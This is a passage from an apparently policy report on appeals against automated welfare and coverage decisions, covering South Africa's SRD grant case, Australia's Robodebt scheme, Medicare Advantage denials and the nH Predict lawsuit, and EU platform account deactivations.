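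For the same reason, better software might not help much. The current system only looks up names and compares a total with R624. A more capable AI could ask the man what his deposits were for and accept his answer if the undertaker's invoice matched it. It would then approve more people than the budget covers, and the government would have to find more money, lower the threshold or keep the cruder check.

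Twala's order would have changed the system for everyone. He struck down the database and bank checks and the spending cap, and required SASSA to take applications at its offices. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that a person has a legal right to receive, so funeral contributions would count as neither. He deleted the word "not" from the regulation that barred new evidence on appeal, so that applicants could submit it. He also found the grant and the threshold too low, but left the new amounts to the government, which had four months to produce a plan.

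### The government's case

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Bizcommunity's *SRD grant increase is "simply unaffordable" says Treasury* reports the Treasury's estimate that paying an inflation-adjusted grant to 18 million people would cost R93.5 billion a year, compared with R35.2 billion in March 2025. The upper estimate at the hearing was R139 billion, for a larger grant and a higher threshold. Paying R430 a month to 18 million people comes to about R93 billion a year in total, so the extra cost would be nearer R58 billion on the lower estimate and R104 billion on the upper one. Sunday Times' *SRD grant expansion could cost extra R93.5bn annually, Treasury warns* (2026) describes the full R93.5 billion and R139 billion as additional spending.

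Even R58 billion is a lot for a government that was spending about R250 billion a year on all social grants and running a budget deficit of R322 billion. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, argued that any increase would come at the expense of other priorities and that borrowing is only deferred taxation. The applicants' advocate, Jason Brickhill, replied that they wanted gradual increases. He put the cost of the R20 rise in 2024 at about R2 billion, according to Damons (2026) in *South Africa*. SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* reports that he also told the court the government had never spent the grant's full budget. The unspent money would have paid grants to some of the people the checks excluded, but nowhere near all 18 million.

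The state also defended the checks as a way to prevent wrong payments. Marcus said any reasonable system needs safeguards and one handling millions of applications must make some compromises. The Treasury had told Twala that no other method proved individual income as reliably, and that without the bank check SASSA would in effect be paying everyone. SASSA's advocate, Herman van Eeden, said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automated decisions with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. SASSA says the banks now leave out some deposits, such as child support grants.

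These are good reasons to automate the first decision but weaker reasons to automate the appeal, where an official would need to review only disputed refusals. That could still be a heavy workload, since some 6.5 million people on the system do not receive the grant, though many of them may not qualify.

The Treasury defines income as "any money which the applicant can use in a given month to survive". This makes sense for emergency relief, because someone who receives a R1,000 gift needs less help that month. But the funeral contributions are not income even under this definition, because the man owed the money to an undertaker and could not live on it. The bank's total does not show that he owed it.

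The department and SASSA rejected the claim that online applications excluded people. They argued that the complaints in the case came from X, which showed that applicants could get online, but this is evidence only about the people who complained there. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people too poor to buy a cellphone could not get help at SASSA's offices, and Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks, email assistance and outreach programmes.

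The remaining arguments concern who may decide how the government spends its money. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively "within its available resources". The Treasury argued that Twala had told the government how to spend its money without enough regard for the separation of powers. Business Day's editorial *Deference to separation of powers must prevail in litmus tests for Treasury* (2026) takes the same view of budgets, but also criticises the government for failing to settle its policy on a basic income.

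Twala had tried to respect this limit by setting no amounts. But the Treasury estimates that his definition of income would by itself add R60 billion a year to spending, so a court can greatly change a budget even without setting amounts. A rule that courts could never interfere with a regulation that saves money would be worse for recipients, because the government could then reduce the constitutional right to very little by budgeting for fewer people than qualify.

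### Whether recipients hold a claim

The minister sets the conditions by regulation and can tighten them for millions of people at once, as happened in April 2022. SASSA uses software to decide whether each person meets them. The tribunal can overrule these decisions, but not on evidence that SASSA never had. So in any given month, the grant is for most practical purposes a permission. Twala found that even among successful applicants, 10% to 15% received nothing each month.

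Over time, the courts have given recipients some protection. The Black Sash got the threshold raised about four months after the minister cut it, and Twala's order went much further. The state had asked Twala for about two years to fix the system, which he thought was too long for people who did not know where their next meal would come from. But his order has no effect while the appeal is pending, and Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled on 25 November 2026. By then, recipients had waited 22 months.

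The court's ruling may also determine how long any claim could last. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 but still funds it annually, and its lawyers argue that Parliament creates a new grant each year. Twala held that the grant became permanent when the government moved it from disaster law into social assistance law. If the appeal court agrees and upholds his order, recipients will have a claim that Parliament can still amend but that the minister cannot ration through an online form. If the court accepts the state's view, a better appeal might win the man his R370 for the month of the funeral, but it would give him no right to a grant once that year's funding ended.

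## Australia's Robodebt, where tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

Australians who received a Robodebt notice had a better right of appeal than South Africans have when software refuses them the relief grant. They could go to a tribunal outside the department that sent the notice, and the tribunal could reconsider the whole case and cancel the debt. Its members repeatedly ruled against the department's method, but the scheme ran until late 2019. In all, the department raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. Terry Carney, a law professor, had decided some of the appeals as a part-time tribunal member.

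Much of the public evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, traces the scheme to a 2015 budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from recovering benefits that people had supposedly received while under-reporting their wages.

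### Spreading a year's pay over 26 fortnights

Australian law ties working-age benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. The tax office had no fortnightly figures, only the total each employer had paid a person over some period, which the employer could give as the whole financial year. Robodebt's software compared that total with the income the person had reported to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit for each.

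Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13. She claims a benefit only while she has no work, and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to zero, she appears to owe all 13 payments, or A$6,500, although she actually owes nothing. The department's 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee, brings the bill to A$7,150.

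Averaging is safe only for someone whose earnings hardly vary. Carney cites the department's own data showing that this was true of fewer than one client in ten.

This simple rule involved no machine learning. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who described the scheme as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence about the mistakes a more capable system would make. Such a system might have suspected that the woman's earnings were irregular, but it could not have worked out her paydays from an annual total, so somebody would still have had to ask her employer.

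Before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. Carney (2018) points out in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that only 7% of mismatches ended in a debt. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three past years, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

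### Old payslips and new deductions

Recipients now had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

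Many people never responded. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact, and letters often went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. Others harmed their own case by correctly confirming their annual income total, because nobody had warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had put through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

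If the woman was still on benefits, the department deducted the money from her payments. If she was no longer on benefits, it required her to agree to a repayment plan, and it could send debt collectors or seize her tax refund. Some people first learned of their debt from a collector. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting wrong debts, families who had received demands at Christmas, and the suicide of a young man.

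### Why the rulings did not spread

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had two tiers. The first heard welfare cases in private, with only the recipient present, and did not publish its decisions (Kyrou 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Either side could then take the case to the second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

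In March 2017 a recipient's case came before Carney at the first tier. He told the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It sent a written submission that left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, so in law there was no debt.

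The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the decision, and the department did not appeal. It continued averaging everyone else's income and did not mention the ruling in later cases, although its duties as a litigant required it to. It treated other adverse rulings the same way. When a tribunal member told it to recalculate a debt from payslips, it did so only for that person.

Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in around 114. Some of these decisions came after the scheme had ended. The department reasoned that it could continue because not every member rejected the method. First-tier rulings did not bind other members, so only a higher ruling could have settled the question. A recipient who had just won had no reason to seek one, and the department gained more from the uncertainty than it could expect to from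 an appeal. According to Austaxpolicy, only one case had reached the second tier by 2018, brought by a recipient who had won a recalculation but still thought the new figure was too high.

In May 2018, a department official recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Carney told the inquiry the department had usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake.

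Officials' ignorance of the rulings also played a part. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The law required the secretary of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the secretary about them.

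Few people appealed. They had to go through internal review first, and to dispute a debt they had to work out how the department had calculated it. The 545 decisions on averaging amount to about one for every 1,460 debts. Carney estimates that one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, though he seems to count only the 431 adverse rulings. Even if all 545 people had won, more than 99.9% of the debts would have stood.

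About 79% of these Australian decisions went against the department's method, whereas South Africa's tribunal reportedly rejects 99% of appeals. The Australian tribunal was therefore far better at correcting the cases it heard, but the department could raise more debts in a week than the tribunal ruled on in six years.

The government did not reappoint Carney to the tribunal in the year he repeatedly ruled against the scheme. He had reapplied and was surprised by the decision. This does not prove retaliation, but members who need the government to renew their appointments may reasonably wonder whether their rulings will hurt their chances.

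### What officials said

In 2018 the department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, rejected Carney's criticism, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reposts. He said the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had independently found that the system met all legal requirements and calculated debts accurately "when the required information is entered". But the software used averaging mostly when people had not entered that information.

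The Ombudsman's approval was also less reliable than it appeared, because officials had misled him. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first gave him only a new in-house opinion, which cited no statute or case, that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". After he pressed them, they handed over the 2014 advice and told him that the proposal had since changed to let people correct their figures. That was false, because people had been able to do so from the start.

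The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, one of the officials involved, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence against Wilson or Withnell. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Morrison said he had followed his department's advice in good faith and that the advice was wrong.

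The "last resort" argument is weak because the department had legal powers to get the real figures from employers, and had used them for years. It largely stopped using them because the savings depended on keeping its staff out of the process. A recipient's failure to reply was also poor evidence of a debt, since the letter might have gone to an old address. Still, a benefits agency cannot let everyone who ignores its letters keep an overpayment, and the Royal Commission accepted that some recipients owed money.

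These events complicate the idea that human officials protect recipients because they can refuse unlawful orders. The software removed compliance officers who might have noticed that a debt was wrong, but human officials misled the Ombudsman and human lawyers recommended against an appeal.

### From one person's debt to everyone's

In 2019 two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court, in *Masterton* and *Amato*. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department could either defend the method and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt as zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, much as it had done with the tribunal, but also agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September he advised that averaged data could not support a debt without further evidence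 that the person's earnings had been steady.

The government then settled *Amato* and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, a minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on tax-office data alone.

Carney had reached much the same conclusion 32 months before *Amato*. *Amato* also concerned only one person's debt, but a federal court made the declaration in public and the government's lawyer agreed with it, so the department could no longer treat the point as one tribunal member's opinion. The case changed the rule for everyone because the government conceded. If the department had cancelled both debts early enough, as it tried to do with Masterton's, the court might never have ruled.

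The declaration did not return anyone else's money. To get theirs back, recipients started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement, with a few people suing on behalf of a large group. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts, a figure that Carney takes to include the refunds. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement, which the court approved in 2021, added A$112 million, including legal costs, and barred the government from pursuing the invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

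The Royal Commission came too late to stop the scheme, but it uncovered much of the concealment. SBS notes that the 2021 settlement had not taken that evidence into account. The recipients' lawyers appealed in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that the recipients' law firm expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. They make up less than a quarter of those who had received unfounded debts, though some of the others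 may not have been eligible. The settlement works out at an average of A$3,800 for each person registered. Even a remedy for a whole group can miss many people if each has to apply.

### The three tests

Recipients formally held a claim, because Parliament set the condition and an outside tribunal could overrule the department's decision on whether a person had met it. The condition was actual income in each fortnight.

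The department's software in effect applied a condition that Parliament had never enacted, under which a person whose earnings varied could lose money she had been entitled to. Someone who appealed could get the right condition restored. Everyone else had something closer to a permission, since the department could take back a lawful payment and nobody outside made it stop. According to the argument about automation, appeals will fail because the tribunal comes to depend on the administrator or its software. At Robodebt's tribunal, however, most members who considered averaging doubted it, and the department kept the scheme going by applying each ruling only to the case it decided. The third test therefore has to be whether an outsider can overrule the administrator's rule as well as its decision in a single case.

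### Whether it could happen again

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal on 14 October 2024. It must publish decisions involving significant legal conclusions, it can compel a department to attend, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. A senior panel can also issue guidance that most other members must consider. Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling, but the president could then alert ministers and ask a separate council to investigate.

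Carney is less confident, because a tribunal notices a systemic problem only when enough people appeal. He points to the software that suspends jobseekers' payments when they appear to have missed a requirement. In one quarter, 194,670 people, about 30% of those subject to the requirements, had a payment suspended. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the government was running the system unlawfully. Parliament had replaced an automatic penalty with one that required somebody to consider the jobseeker's circumstances, but nobody had reprogrammed the software. Few people lost their benefits permanently, but a short suspension can leave someone without money for food or rent.

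The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, published algorithms, and a body to audit them. It also recommended that the department stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but in 2026 the Attorney-General was still developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* reports that the information commissioner's office checked 23 agencies that may automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so through the official publication scheme.

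Parliament has been considering changes in opposite directions. The Senate passed a bill to let human assessors override a tool that classifies older people's care needs, but the lower house had not yet voted on it when iTnews reported on the bill. A government bill on disability support would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warns that such decisions would be harder to review. Carney could use simple arithmetic and the text of the statute to show that averaging was wrong, but a tribunal may find it much harder to check a computer's judgement of how much help a disabled person needs.

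## Medicare coverage denials, which are often overturned and rarely appealed

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. The government pays doctors and hospitals directly in traditional Medicare, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the benefits. Medicare Advantage plans had 33 million members in 2024. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. If the insurer refuses, patients can appeal to reviewers outside the company and eventually to a federal court. They can also submit new medical evidence, unlike applicants for South Africa's relief grant.

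Robodebt cases depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which a payslip could prove. Applying Medicare's conditions often takes more judgement. Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a woman recovering from a broken hip still meets that condition on her twentieth day.

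### Two accounts of nH Predict

The best-known dispute about software in these decisions concerns UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In July 2019, naviHealth began managing nursing-facility coverage for UnitedHealth's plans, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year. naviHealth's staff use a prediction tool called nH Predict. In November 2023, patients and patients' estates sued, seeking to represent everyone who had lost benefits because of the tool.

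Both sides summarise their case in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients of similar demographics to estimate how long she should need care. They say UnitedHealth treats this estimate as the main factor in how much care it covers, and forces its nurses and doctors to follow it precisely. UnitedHealth answers that physicians, not AI, decided to refuse coverage.

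UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's procedure. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, work with patients and facilities. They may approve coverage but not deny it. When a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. According to the memorandum, nH Predict only helps patients and staff plan for the care patients will need next.

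Suppose the tool finds that patients like the woman with the broken hip typically stayed for 17 days. That would help a coordinator book a home nurse in time, but it would reveal little about whether she can climb her stairs on day 18. If 17 days is the median, up to half of the earlier patients stayed longer. An insurer that ended coverage on the predicted day would make much the same mistake as Robodebt, using an average in place of a fact about one person. The prediction might also be too short for everyone if insurers had cut off some of the earlier patients before they were ready to leave.

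Whether UnitedHealth did this is in dispute, and a doctor's signature on each denial would not settle it. A physician can sign after weighing the case, or because disagreeing with the software would count against her. Better evidence would be how often the medical directors departed from the software's prediction and what happened to them when they did.

The parties disagree less about what happened to Gene Lokken, the Wisconsin man whose estate leads the case. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that others appealed on his behalf and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it denies that the software made the decision.

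### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven legal claims, several of them because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. The other two are based on the insurance contract. The plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise and need not decide whether nH Predict is accurate.

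This makes the case a weaker test of automated denials than the publicity suggests. If the plaintiffs win, an insurer could try to avoid the next lawsuit by rewriting its documents to mention software. Federal rules limit insurers more firmly. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use a tool to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

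The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also disclose the incentives for care coordinators and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The court did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs cannot run the program to look for errors.

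The same order cites a 2024 investigation by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court mentioned this finding to explain why older documents were relevant, and left for later whether the tool decides coverage. The increase is suggestive, but UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth and its software together, so the effect of the predictions cannot be separated from that of new reviewers and new policies.

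In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known about nH Predict. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices that companies have filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

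The court has not yet let the plaintiffs represent a wider class, and it has made no finding that nH Predict denied anyone care. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, but the court has since reopened the timetable. As of 12 October 2026, the newest entry in Georgetown Law's list of filings was another scheduling order, dated 18 September. Two plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull, were suing in their own names in September 2025, but representatives of their estates had replaced them a year later.

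### The appeal ladder

Patients do not normally have to start with a lawsuit. A Medicare Advantage member whose insurer refuses a treatment can appeal through five levels, each with its own deadline:

1. **The insurer's reconsideration.** The patient has 65 days from the date on the denial notice to ask the plan to look again. If she has not yet had the treatment, the plan generally has 30 days to decide, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her health.
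2. **The independent review entity.** If the plan upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the file to an outside organisation that works under contract to Medicare. The patient does not have to ask. The same limits of 30 days and 72 hours generally apply.
3. **An administrative law judge.** The patient has 60 days to request a hearing before a judge in the federal health department, and in 2026 the dispute must be worth at least $200.
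4. **The Medicare Appeals Council.** Either side has 60 days to ask this body, also in the health department, to review the judge's decision.
5. **A federal district court.** The patient has another 60 days to sue, and in 2026 at least $1,960 must be at stake.

In this report's terms, the first level is internal review and the others are external appeals. The health department runs Medicare and employs the judges at the third and fourth levels, but the insurer controls neither the department nor the judges.

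A patient whose insurer wants to stop paying for her stay in a nursing facility can use a separate, faster appeal process. The facility must give her written notice at least two days before coverage ends. She has until noon on the day before the end date to appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside group of medical reviewers paid by Medicare. The reviewers should decide by the end of the day after they receive the records they need. If the notice comes on Monday and coverage ends on Wednesday, she must appeal by noon on Tuesday, possibly while confused or in pain. If she stays in the facility and loses the appeal, she must pay for the extra days herself.

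Medicare coverage is a strong claim by the three tests. Congress and CMS set the main conditions, and since 2024 insurers have not been allowed to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. The insurer decides whether a patient meets the conditions, and several outsiders can overrule it, but only if somebody starts an appeal.

### What happens to 1,000 denials

KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest national figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), using data that insurers report to CMS. In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals in full or in part.

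The table applies these percentages to 1,000 denials and compares them with traditional Medicare, whose latest comparable appeal figures are from fiscal year 2022.

| Out of 1,000 denials | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 | 936 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 | 46 |
| Appealed and overturned, at least in part | 93 | 18 |

Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often than Robodebt's targets did. Even so, about 907 of every 1,000 denials stand, nearly all because nobody appealed. An insurer that reverses a wrong denial pays only what it already owed, so one bill in Congress would penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often.

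All the Medicare Advantage appeals in the table were first-level appeals, which go to the insurer. Insurers reversed the denial in four out of five of them, a higher rate than one would expect from internal review. KFF suggests that the insurer may have been wrong to refuse, or that the doctor's first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The patient waits in either case, but the first problem would require correcting a faulty rule, and the second would require a better request form.

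Denial rates can also mislead because insurers differ in how often they require approval. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the large insurers, while Elevance Health denied 4.2%, the lowest. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members, as did Humana. An insurer that requires approval only for doubtful treatments will deny a larger share of requests. Centene had both many requests and a high denial rate, resulting in about 36 denials per 100 members.

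CMS has not collected these data by type of service, so they do not separate nursing care from scans or chemotherapy. The agency is piloting more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Until then, the national figures cannot show whether tools such as nH Predict are associated with more denials or more reversals.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

The 80.7% does not show that insurers were wrong about four-fifths of all denials, because the people who appealed were not a random sample of those refused. They or their doctors chose to appeal, and a doctor with limited time will probably pick the cases she expects to win.

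Let *u* be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, and assume that every reversal corrected an error. Then out of 1,000 denials, 93 + 885*u* were wrong and either reversed or never appealed. That total is 93 if *u* is zero, about 359 if *u* is 30%, and about 807 if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones were reversed. The appeal figures don't show which value of *u* is right.

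Selection can also leave strong cases unappealed. The sickest patients may have the strongest cases but be the least able to pursue them, and someone without a persistent doctor or relative may never appeal. Since 2019, the share of denials that people appealed has risen from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. If patients had already been appealing all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. This is only a slight hint that many good cases go unappealed, because the mix of denials may also have changed.

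Measuring the error rate requires independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the federal health department did this with a sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

That is far below the 81% success rate, so a patient who took that rate as the chance that her own denial was wrong would badly overestimate it. Still, if the 13% held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests that year. They reversed only about 380,000 refusals on appeal, some presumably because of late paperwork, so at least 150,000 wrong refusals would have stood. This is a rough estimate because the sample is old and the rules for insurers have since become stricter.

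The success rate of appeals in traditional Medicare, 28.7% in 2022, has the same weakness. It does not show that the government's reviewers were more accurate than private insurers, because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few kinds of service. The rate also varied by service, from 22% for certain hospital outpatient services to 64% for medical equipment and supplies.

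### The WISeR pilot

On 1 January 2026, CMS began extending prior authorization in traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot runs in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Private contractors use AI and other software to help review requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some orthopaedic treatments for pain.

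CMS chose these services because it considers them vulnerable to fraud or abuse, and it has some reason to think that prior authorization can save money. KFF reports that an earlier programme for non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. CMS expanded that programme nationwide after it met the agency's requirements, which included maintaining patients' access to care. A useless implant also doesn't benefit the patient, who still has to recover from the operation.

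Software may screen the requests, but under the pilot's rules only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A provider whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence as often as it likes. But it can file a formal appeal only after it has treated the patient and Medicare has refused the bill. A small clinic may not want to take that risk with an expensive implant.

Doctors' groups and members of Congress objected to how CMS pays the contractors, who receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay for a service. A contractor therefore earns more when its clinicians refuse more requests. CMS adjusts the share for measures of quality, and a contractor that refused everything would soon attract attention. Borderline cases are more worrying, because either decision is defensible but the contractor earns money only if it refuses.

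As with nH Predict, human review protects patients only to the extent that clinicians can safely disagree with the software. The review would be stronger if the clinicians worked for someone whose income did not depend on their decisions. Appeals are unlikely to compensate for weak review if WISeR resembles the rest of traditional Medicare, where only 18 in 1,000 denials were overturned in 2022. The contractor would then keep its share of the savings from nearly every denial, whether or not the denial was correct.

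### Software that writes appeals

Patients have begun to get their own software, from services such as Claimable and Fight Health Insurance, which use AI to draft an appeal letter from the denial notice and the patient's medical details. These tools can find the coverage rule that applies and produce a letter in minutes, which matters when the deadline is close, but they cannot supply a test result that the doctor never recorded. Any success rates these services report will also be subject to selection bias, because their customers are people who were willing to appeal.

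Easier appeals could help more patients get treatment while lowering the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose tools that make appealing easier doubled the number of appeals from 115 to 230 per 1,000 denials, and only half of the additional appeals succeeded. The number of successful appeals would rise from 93 to about 150, but the success rate would fall from 81% to about 65%. An insurer could cite that lower rate as evidence that its denials had become more accurate.

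## Account deactivation on work platforms and the EU's right to human review

A ride-hailing driver or food courier whose platform blocks her account has usually had nobody to ask but the platform, whereas a Medicare patient whose insurer refuses a treatment can go to reviewers outside the company. The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given them some protection against fully automated decisions. A newer directive on platform work adds stronger rights, but most member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write it into national law.

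### How a platform blocks an account

A block usually starts with a signal from software. The platform's fraud detection may flag a driver for taking a detour that raised the fare, or for accepting trips she did not mean to complete. Her average customer rating may fall below the platform's minimum. Or the app may ask for a selfie and fail to match it with the photo on file, which the platform treats as a sign that someone else is using the account. The system can then immediately stop offering her work and send her a message, often without details. Staff may look at the case afterwards and either restore the account or close it permanently.

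A driver whose account is blocked loses her income from the platform but still has to make the payments on her car. She may also lose the use of her rating and her record of completed trips, which can take years to build up.

The contract gives the driver few grounds to contest a deactivation. Uber updates its community guidelines regularly and warns that people can lose access to the platform because of unforeseen situations as well as breaches of the guidelines. Uber writes the conditions, decides whether she has met them and hears her complaint, so unless a law limits this, her account is a permission that Uber can revoke.

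### The drivers who went to court in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers, mostly from Britain, had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Two cases mainly concerned how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and scored drivers' likelihood of fraud. In the third, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the third case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had told all four that the decision was final, but had told only one what the alleged fraud was.

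The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, as Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains.

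Uber answered that people had made the decisions. It said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, staff then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

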